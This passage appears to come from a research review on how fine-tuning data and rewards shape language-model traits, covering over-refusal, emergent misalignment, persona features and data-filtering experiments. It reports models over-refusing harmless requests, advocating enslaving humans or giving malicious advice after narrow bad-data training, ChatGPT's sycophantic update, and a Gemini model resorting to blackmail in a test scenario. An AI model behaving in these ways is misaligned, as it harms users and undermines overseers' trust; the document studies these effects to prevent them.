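| Reason that names the requested action | 4–5% | 72–80% |

The ranges cover two benchmarks of each kind. Removing the stock refusal and naming the requested action roughly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but also raised the share of harmful prompts answered by 2 to 3 points. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with a somewhat larger increase in harmful prompts answered. Kim and Kim's explanation is that a stock refusal teaches the model to associate dangerous-sounding words with a fixed reply, whereas a specific reason ties the response to what the user wants to do.

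Another remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues had suspected that their models became overcautious because the training data lacked such examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tests this idea by taking refusal-triggering phrases from harmful training prompts and building 248 harmless examples around them. These examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones.

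Adding general examples can still reduce over-refusal when refusals dominate the data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a separate stage of safety training for a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model. The researchers kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful replies fixed and varied the amount of general data. When general data made up 10% of the mix, the model refused 11 of 34 harmless prompts. At 50%, it refused only 2, but it also failed to refuse 2 of 16 harmful prompts. At 60%, it refused 4 of the harmless prompts, but this increase could easily be chance in such a small test with one run per mixture.

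An earlier step in the same project was closer to reweighting. The model had been refusing some requests for advice on helping a friend in a crisis, so Menezes and colleagues raised the number of helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating those about crises, and over-refusals fell from 8 of 34 prompts to 4. In a larger test, the finished model refused 97% of 218 harmful prompts and 9% of 184 harmless ones.

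### Choosing the dose, the source and the labels

Developers have to find suitable numbers of safety examples and harmless examples by experiment, varying both. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a grid of training runs that combine 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal. A mix of 1,200 of each gave balanced results on validation prompts.

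In Zhang and colleagues' tests with maths data, over-refusal generally rose as unsafe answers fell, but adding more Aegis safety examples sometimes increased unsafe answers. They suggest the model had overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the selected examples.

Each dose needs several runs, because results varied between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) offers a reasonable template for testing. It uses 420 harmful prompts, 350 harmless ones and five seeds, with a fresh sample of the training data for each seed. A language model judges the replies, because searching for stock phrases misses many refusals by fine-tuned models.

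Training metrics can't replace testing whether a model refuses new harmful prompts. In one of Menezes and colleagues' attempts at preference tuning, the model learned to rank refusals above harmful replies in almost every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts when it had to write its own replies.

If most of the bad examples come from one dataset or one source model, dropping that source is simpler than ranking every example, but it also removes whatever else the model would have learned from it. Xiao and Aranguri checked maths performance after dropping the data from four source models, but a developer should also check over-refusal and the skills for which those models were chosen. A smaller step is to read a sample of examples from each source and filter only the sources with many errors.

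Checking that supposed refusals really are refusals takes little compute, and Zhang and colleagues' results with BeaverTails suggest doing it before any more elaborate selection. But even correctly labelled examples may not be useful. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) analysed 200 training pairs, half of them refusals and half helpful replies, and looked for pairs that mainly affected unintended features inside the model. Retraining without those pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. This result is tentative because the method relies on a simple model of refusals that was right 69.6% of the time on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

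Swapping labels requires more care than removing pairs, because a mistaken swap teaches the model the wrong behaviour. Some of Xiao and Aranguri's highest-scoring pairs are debatable, since many developers would allow a poem mocking a public figure. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response needlessly refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. Removing only the highest-scoring pairs leaves examples like this in place and gives them more relative weight, which may be why over-refusal rose slightly. A developer should therefore decide which requests the model ought to refuse, then read pairs from both ends of the ranking before changing any labels.

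## Persona traits and broad misalignment

A small change to the training data can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection to it. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with code with security holes. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the prompts gave an educational reason for writing insecure code, so the code alone does not explain the result.

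In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions stayed aligned. This comparison is in effect a test of rewriting every response in the dataset.

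### A persona the model already contains

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. A model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them unpleasant. When it is fine-tuned on wrong advice, its loss starts high because a helpful assistant would be unlikely to give such advice. The model could lower the loss by memorising thousands of wrong answers, but strengthening a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on all of them at once. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

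To look for such a character, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and tested the ones that had grown most. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them much less misaligned.

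Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

Trait directions taken from a model during pretraining can still influence its behavior after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions from successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and added them to a later, fine-tuned version of the model. For one trait, directions from about halfway through pretraining onwards clearly strengthened the trait.

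However, a single villainous character does not fit every case. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. Asking a model about its character is therefore a poor test for broad misalignment.

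Fine-tuning on web text, much of it about villains, caused little misalignment in one study, even though villains in the pretraining data may be the source of the persona. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned chat models on up to 1,000 of these documents, lightly edited and paired with suitable prompts. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6%, and almost a third of the answers in that run were incoherent.

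Training Gemma 3 instead on prompts and responses that a language model wrote from the same documents made up to 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs based on random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers at the same learning rate. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but only when it was presented as a chatbot's answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the format or the machine-written style was responsible. Vetter and colleagues did not try upweighting such documents during pretraining, and these results are little evidence of what that would do.

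### How much bad data is enough

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for insecure code it took 75%. At 5%, their tests found no misaligned answers, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. A developer who monitored this feature could have noticed the problem before it appeared in the model's answers.

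The tests may also fail to detect misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) resembled the coding data. It did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Diluting bad data can hide the problem without removing it, so developers should also test the model in contexts that resemble the suspect data.

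### Unequal effects of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether the choice of bad examples matters. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one pass on wrong career advice, then repeated the experiment with advice on cars and education. For each altered dataset, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

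| Career advice used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Random 5% only | slightly above 45% |
| Most influential 5% only | up to 60% |
| Least influential 5% only | as low as 20% |

Removing data also shortens training, which could have affected the results. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of steps, and the results barely changed.

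Choosing which examples to train on had a much larger effect than choosing which to remove. Removing the worst fifth of the dataset reduced misalignment by only 5 percentage points, because the remaining 4,720 examples still trained the model to give bad advice. Training on just 295 well-chosen examples produced more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. So a developer has to find most of the bad examples to prevent this behaviour, but a few hundred are enough to cause it.

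The least influential examples were also less effective at teaching the model to give bad career advice. After training on only the bottom 20%, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples. Part of the difference in broad misalignment therefore reflects how well the model learned the narrow task.

### Repeating the top 1%

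When Paulo and colleagues trained on 1% of the data for one pass, the model hardly became misaligned. When they repeated the most influential 1% until training had as many steps as a full run, most of the misalignment came back. The least influential 1%, repeated just as often, had little effect.

One pass probably did so little because it had so few training steps. One percent of the data is 59 examples, or about four steps at a batch size of 16. The learning rate takes ten steps to reach its full value, so the pass ended while it was still rising. In a full-length run of about 369 steps, the model sees each of the 59 examples about 100 times.

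This is an extreme form of reweighting, with a weight of about 100 for the chosen examples and zero for everything else. It shows that 59 conversations can contain most of what the model needs to become broadly misaligned, but upweighting them within an ordinary dataset might not have the same effect, because thousands of good responses would push the model the other way. Making 1% of a dataset count for half of the total would require a weight of 99, and anyone who checked for repetition would easily spot it.

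### What the harmfulness classifier missed

Paulo and colleagues also ranked the advice with WildGuard, the safety classifier. Removing the 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%, compared with almost 55% when they ranked by influence scores instead. WildGuard had labelled every example unsafe, so the ranking depended on its confidence score for each label, which its developers had not designed for comparing pieces of bad career advice.

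The examples suggest another reason, which is that the most influential responses are much more absurd than the least influential ones. One of the ten most influential recommends telling job interviewers that a career gap was undercover work for an intelligence agency. Another tells a landscaper to prepare for a career in interior design by watching home renovation shows for six months. One of the ten least influential suggests that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. None of these answers is dangerous in the way that a safety classifier is meant to detect.

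To test this impression, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Influence rose moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. They say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

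Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain some of the disagreement, because their grader counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers. For now, a developer shouldn't assume that either the most blatant or the most subtle errors are the ones to remove first.

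### Rankings from other models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential 20% of examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. However, the influence rankings were only partly similar across models. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs accounts for only a small part of the differences between models.

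We should expect some disagreement because the gradient and curvature in the influence formula both depend on what the model learned earlier. Two models can therefore both rate an answer as bad but learn different amounts from it.

The retraining results were more encouraging than the correlations. Rankings from other models still changed OLMo's misalignment in the right direction, though by less than its own ranking did. Choosing a similar model did not reliably help, since the best substitute sometimes came from a different family. A developer could reasonably use a small model's ranking as a first screen, but should recompute the scores on the target model before relying on the exact order.

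### Predicting trait shifts before training

Paulo and colleagues computed their influence scores on a model that was already misaligned. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which let a developer screen data before any fine-tuning. They tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate.

The method starts with a short description of the trait, which a language model uses to write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The target model then answers questions under both kinds of instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this calculation.

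To screen a dataset, the developer uses the vector to compute the Projection Difference score, described earlier, for each example. A high average score predicts that training on the dataset will strengthen the trait, and the individual scores show which examples to inspect.

Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify data that will produce a trait. Kowal and colleagues tested this independently for evil and sycophancy by filtering data and retraining, and got the mixed results described earlier. They also found that scores based on persona vectors agreed with one another more than with ordinary influence scores. The two approaches seem to pick out partly different examples, so it may be worth reading the top-ranked examples from both.

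*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) points to limits on what activations can predict. It examined 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. About half of the average change in activations was common to all 24 versions, apparently because any fine-tuning produces it. A developer should therefore compare a predicted shift with the shift from an ordinary dataset of the same size. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not produce opposite changes in activations. Of six groups of traits that tended to occur together in behaviour, only the one related to empathy was also clear in the activations.

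Developers can also use short training runs to predict how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a model shows a persona on the subject it was trained on and on other subjects. The two rates often lie on a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches out rates close to 0% and 100%. A developer could fit this line to earlier runs, then estimate the wider effect of a new run from tests on the training subject alone. But the slope depends on the training method, and was steeper when training changed only the model's early layers.

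A developer should also check whether the model already has a trait before trying to strengthen it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a quick screen that uses 20 to 40 prompts and doesn't change the model. The screen and a much more resource-intensive test agreed on whether a trait could be increased for 49 of 53 traits in one model and 46 of 52 in another.

### Two changes to ChatGPT's character

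All of these experiments changed data on purpose, but OpenAI has described two cases in which its own training accidentally changed a released model's character. Both involved rewards in reinforcement learning, where weights apply to the signals that score the model's answers instead of to stored examples.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding the new reward reduced the relative weight of the existing ones, just as giving some training examples more weight reduces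 the relative weight of the rest.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no weights and no retraining experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

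The second case is less serious, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

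OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward specific to it. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

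OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop then spread the habit. Some of the model's own answers became training examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned the creatures. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of filtering.

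The 2.5% is a share of ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI did not say how much of the training used the Nerdy reward, so the case can't show how small a part of training can change a model's character. It does show that a reward meant for one personality can affect the others, and that training on a model's own answers can reinforce a habit. Nobody intended to reward mentions of goblins, so a list of intended changes would not have revealed the cause. OpenAI found it by comparing rewards for answers with and without the words.

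### Training good traits

Most of this evidence is about causing or reducing bad traits. Filtering out bad data is also a limited way to improve a model's character, since it barely changed most of the traits that Rosser and Lee tested. Training on good data can at least undo some damage. When Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model further on about 120 examples of secure code, almost all of the broad misalignment disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

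Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to strengthen good traits directly. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for determining the reward. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same computing power, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and significantly worse on three. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

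The model's scores on the capability tests did not fall. The traits also spread across subjects. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks.

To find out whether the conversations or the rewards caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they compared. This suggests giving more weight to prompts about honesty would do little unless the training also rewards honest answers. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that rewriting responses worked better than upweighting them.

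The new model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because on questions that both models answered, the new one still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But refusing nearly twice as often in everyday conversations is a drawback.

A much smaller experiment suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can also produce broad good behaviour from narrow data. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples that all concerned either harassment or illegal acts. On a test covering many other kinds of harm, even the least successful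 of the resulting models gave unsafe replies about 56 percentage points less often.

Del Pinal and colleagues also varied the ethical theory behind the safety responses. Models trained on consequentialist responses, which judge actions by their results, later agreed more with utilitarian statements. Those trained on responses based on moral rules moved towards rule-based statements. The models therefore seem to have learned more from the narrow data than a general habit of refusing. But safety examples made up half of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few percent would be enough. It also doesn't show how much over-refusal the training would cause, because the main safety test gave no credit for answering harmless requests.

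Developers can also add pretraining documents about well-behaved AI systems. But in all of these experiments, the researchers added or replaced data, or changed what they rewarded. None tested whether giving extra weight to good examples already in the dataset would strengthen a good trait more than giving the same extra weight to random examples.

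## Traits that remain when their examples are removed

Filtering assumes that a trait comes from the examples that show it. If a chatbot keeps telling users that their feelings are valid, the obvious remedy is to delete the training conversations where the assistant does this and train again. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) looks like a good stage for filtering. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compared Gemini models that had only pretraining and SFT with the production versions, which had further training. The two behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, though Google DeepMind doesn't extend this finding to other developers' models.

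In a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reported trying the remedy. They had expected it to work, and it did for refusals but not for most other traits.

### Seven traits and four rankings

Repeating OLMo 3's full fine-tuning for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a smaller setup. They trained the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

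They picked traits that were stronger after this fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Each trait had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

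They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a probe, an activation score and a language model as judge. They built the probe by having a larger OLMo model write responses with and without the trait, then finding the direction that best separated the two. The activation score measures whether fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a training example in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the trait. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

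Removing a targeted 10% of the data generally worked no better than removing 10% at random, except for refusals, and removing 25% helped little more. Removal guided by the probe for ethical frameworks also appeared to work, but the retrained model scored like the midtrained one on every other trait too, so fine-tuning had probably failed to turn it into a chatbot. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data in the judge's order, and the trait declined no faster than under random removal.

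The most surprising failure involved the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for this trait did not make the model use the phrase any less. Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 they removed. Deleting all of them by keyword would have been a cleaner test.

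### A case where filtering worked

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. For each score, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained.

| Removal method | Risky examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
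|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

This rules out a failure of the whole procedure as the explanation, because the judge and the probe can find bad examples, and removing those examples does change a model trained this way. The evidence for EK-FAC is weaker. With 800 test answers per model, its 1.7-point advantage over random removal could easily be chance, so its failure on the broader traits is little evidence about whether filtering can remove them.

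The test was also easy because half of the data was bad, the bad half came from one source, and Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. A trait planted in 1% of a varied dataset would have more closely matched the cases where filtering failed. The judge's instructions may also have suited this test better. For every trait, the instructions were to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as hedging, deference and uncritical compliance. Those signs are more relevant to reckless financial advice than to bold text.

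Random removal lowered misalignment by almost 5 points even though half of the remaining examples were still risky, probably because the model trained for fewer steps. Without the random control, EK-FAC would have appeared to work. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, also shows why this control matters. On Qwen3.5-4B, its targeted filtering cut measured misalignment from 0.021 to 0.009, while random deletion of the same size raised it to 0.041. On GPT-4.1, random deletion did better than targeted filtering, and did so again with a second, independent selection.

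### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also trained the midtrained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, instead of just removing the examples most relevant to a trait. Most of the traits appeared anyway. A model fine-tuned only on programming answers presented both sides of arguments and leaned liberal. It used bold text and validated feelings less than the model trained on everything, and its refusals did not increase.

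They then added to the coding data the quarter of the full dataset that ranked highest for refusal. Refusals returned and were more common than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. Adding a random quarter would have been a useful control, but together with the removal results, the return of refusals is good evidence that they depend on particular examples. It also fits the successful filtering of preference data described earlier. Luo and colleagues may have seen little effect from deleting refusal examples because their smaller cut left most of the refusals in.

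The result for bold text is more disputed. Rosser and Lee rewrote the training data to delete the symbols that mark bold text, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A commenter on the post attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that deleting the symbols did help when applied to the right data. According to the commenter, Rosser and Lee had deleted them only from the coding examples, although the post describes deleting them from the training data in general. The commenter also found that the midtrained model already used bold text in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the test questions were different.

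If the replication is right, it weakens the claim that changing the data can't affect bold text, but it also suggests the model had much of its bolding habit before fine-tuning. The commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code, so the result needs a proper repeat before anyone relies on it.

### Taught a little everywhere, or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the traits that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through a small contribution from every example, so that no small group is responsible. Or the midtrained model may already be able to play an assistant with these traits, and fine-tuning only makes it do so consistently.

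In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the idea behind the persona explanation, which they credit to many earlier writers. The idea extends the earlier account of emergent misalignment to ordinary training, which selects and refines one of the model's many characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. One model they discuss learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

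By the same reasoning, a tidy answer to a coding problem is evidence that a modern chatbot wrote it, and modern chatbots tend to present both sides. If the 10% of examples that most clearly present both sides are deleted, the remaining 90% still point to the same character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this kind of inference explains. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) builds on the idea to study how far a behaviour learned in one context spreads to others.

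If the persona explanation is right, the midtrained model should show the traits whenever it behaves like an assistant. It often doesn't behave like one, because its output drifts away from the question. Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with "Okay", a word that commonly opens it anyway. Separately, they looked at only the answers that were usable as an assistant's reply. Both steps brought the midtrained model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's.

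| Trait | Midtrained model, helped to act as an assistant | Fine-tuned on code only | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | No increase with "Okay" | No increase | Works |
| Validating feelings | Still weaker than after fine-tuning | Appears, but weaker | Little better than random |
| Bold text | Still weaker than after fine-tuning | Appears, but weaker | Little better than random |
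| The other four | Little or no gap left | Appears | Little better than random |

The first two columns agree, which supports the persona explanation for the last four traits. The comparison of usable answers is weak on its own, because only 4% to 30% of the midtrained model's roughly 100 answers per trait were usable, which could be as few as four.

In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers from OLMo's published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the trait appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. For most traits it continued much as the fine-tuned model did, but not for refusals or validating feelings. They conclude that fine-tuning did teach those two. This test probably overstates what the midtrained model would do unaided, because the opening of an answer can already set up what follows, as "On the one hand" sets up a second viewpoint.

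Validating feelings is the trait that fits the persona explanation poorly. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it, and few examples contain the phrase, so removing examples should have eliminated it, but it remained. Perhaps many mildly sympathetic answers teach it together, or perhaps the rankings missed the examples that mattered. Rosser and Lee leave this open.

### Starting before midtraining

Midtraining complicates all of these tests. OLMo 3's midtraining data includes Tülu 3, an earlier fine-tuning dataset that OLMo's developers also used to build part of the data Rosser and Lee filtered. The model may therefore have already seen conversations similar to those removed from fine-tuning. In the comments, Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety lab, said he thinks a meaningful amount of the midtraining data resembles the final fine-tuning mix. He also said that Nathan Lambert, who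 formerly led OLMo's post-training, told him the two stages are becoming hard to tell apart.

They replied that this was why they had repeated some experiments from an earlier checkpoint, which had been pretrained but not midtrained. This model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as before, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same traits.

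Rosser and Lee repeated the removal experiment for two traits, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than it had when training started from the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings at 10%. It still worked less well than they had expected. Models with weaker traits tended to be worse assistants overall, so part of the improvement may not be specific to the traits. Training on narrow data reproduced the traits less fully than it had before.

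The persona explanation predicts both changes if midtraining helps to form the assistant. But the changes are modest, and a model that could barely act as an assistant still picked up traits that were hard to filter out. So the explanation may instead be that many fine-tuning examples each teach a little. Pretraining text could also contain enough about chatbots for fine-tuning to bring out the same character.

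A commenter who had worked on a related problem suggested that both explanations are partly right. In that earlier work, a planted preference, such as one for Catholicism, remained after the removal of every example that seemed likely to cause it. The commenter guessed that training strengthens a persona with the preference, through features scattered across the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the post's authors thought subtle differences in meaning were the more likely cause, and suspected that an expert on Catholicism could see a slight bias in each document. The author still found the persona hypothesis reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, and pointed to a set of experiments at Google DeepMind as a good way to investigate it.

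### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied which model wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits did not persist with OLMo's original responses, which came from other companies' models.

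They then used OLMo's responses only for the 734 of 10,000 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date, and kept Gemini's for the rest. This removed the confusion about dates, but deleting those 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

The persona explanation can account for this. Deleting a response removes only some of the evidence for the old character, which more than 9,000 other responses still support, whereas a new response is evidence for a different character. The explanation also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting changed abstention more reliably than deletion did. However, Google DeepMind could not tell whether the traits remained after deletion because of a persona or because milder examples had escaped the filter.

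The experiment rules out a strong version of the persona explanation, in which pretraining settles the assistant's traits and any fine-tuning data brings them out. The same pretrained model showed or lacked two traits depending on who wrote the responses. The experiment is also evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through unrelated data to another model with the same initial parameters, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters.

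Google DeepMind points out that data attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data. If any large enough part of the dataset can produce the trait, the true effect of removing a few examples is close to zero, so a ranking of examples by that effect may be mostly noise.

### How far the results extend

The small training run is the main reason for caution. Rosser and Lee's model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Its trait scores therefore partly measure whether it can hold a conversation, which any reduction in training could affect. Full fine-tuning uses about 100 times as much data. It might teach more specific habits that filtering could remove, but it might also supply many more examples of each habit and make filtering harder. With 100 questions per trait, moderate effects would be easy to miss.

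Another commenter called the post's title misleading, and one of the authors agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. The results also don't mean that filtering fails in general, since Paulo and colleagues modestly reduced misalignment by removing influential bad advice.

### A check to run before reweighting

Before reweighting any data, a developer can check whether the trait appears after training on unrelated data. Rosser and Lee's coding experiment suggests this check, although they did not test upweighting. The developer fine-tunes the starting model on data with no plausible connection to the trait, such as code, for as many steps as the full run. They then measure the trait in the starting model, the narrowly trained model and the fully trained one. The developer should also report results for usable answers alone, because a model that can't hold a conversation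 may seem to lack traits it already has.

If the model trained on code shows the trait about as often as the fully trained one, the trait doesn't depend on particular examples, and removing the top-ranked ones will probably fail. Doubling their weight may also do little, since the model acquires the trait without them. Replacing responses, or changing the model that writes them, is more promising. If the model trained on code lacks the trait, as it did with refusal, ranking the data is more likely to be worthwhile. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took more compute than all the scoring, so one extra training run at the start could avoid many later.

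A trait that is weaker after training on code is harder to interpret. The tendency to validate feelings was weaker in that test, but removing the highest-ranked examples did not reduce it. In such cases, the developer should try a single removal with a random control before running a full set of experiments.

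## When in training to add or repeat data

Removing fine-tuning examples can't eliminate a trait the model had before fine-tuning, but a developer can change the pretraining or midtraining data instead. Two studies from 2026 did this by adding new text, and their results conflict on timing. In one, documents that appeared only at the very end of pretraining had large effects, while in the other, late additions hardly changed the model's values.

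### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea that models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people write about AI. Much of that writing, from science fiction to safety research, describes AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model prompted to respond as an AI might therefore predict similar behaviour and produce it.

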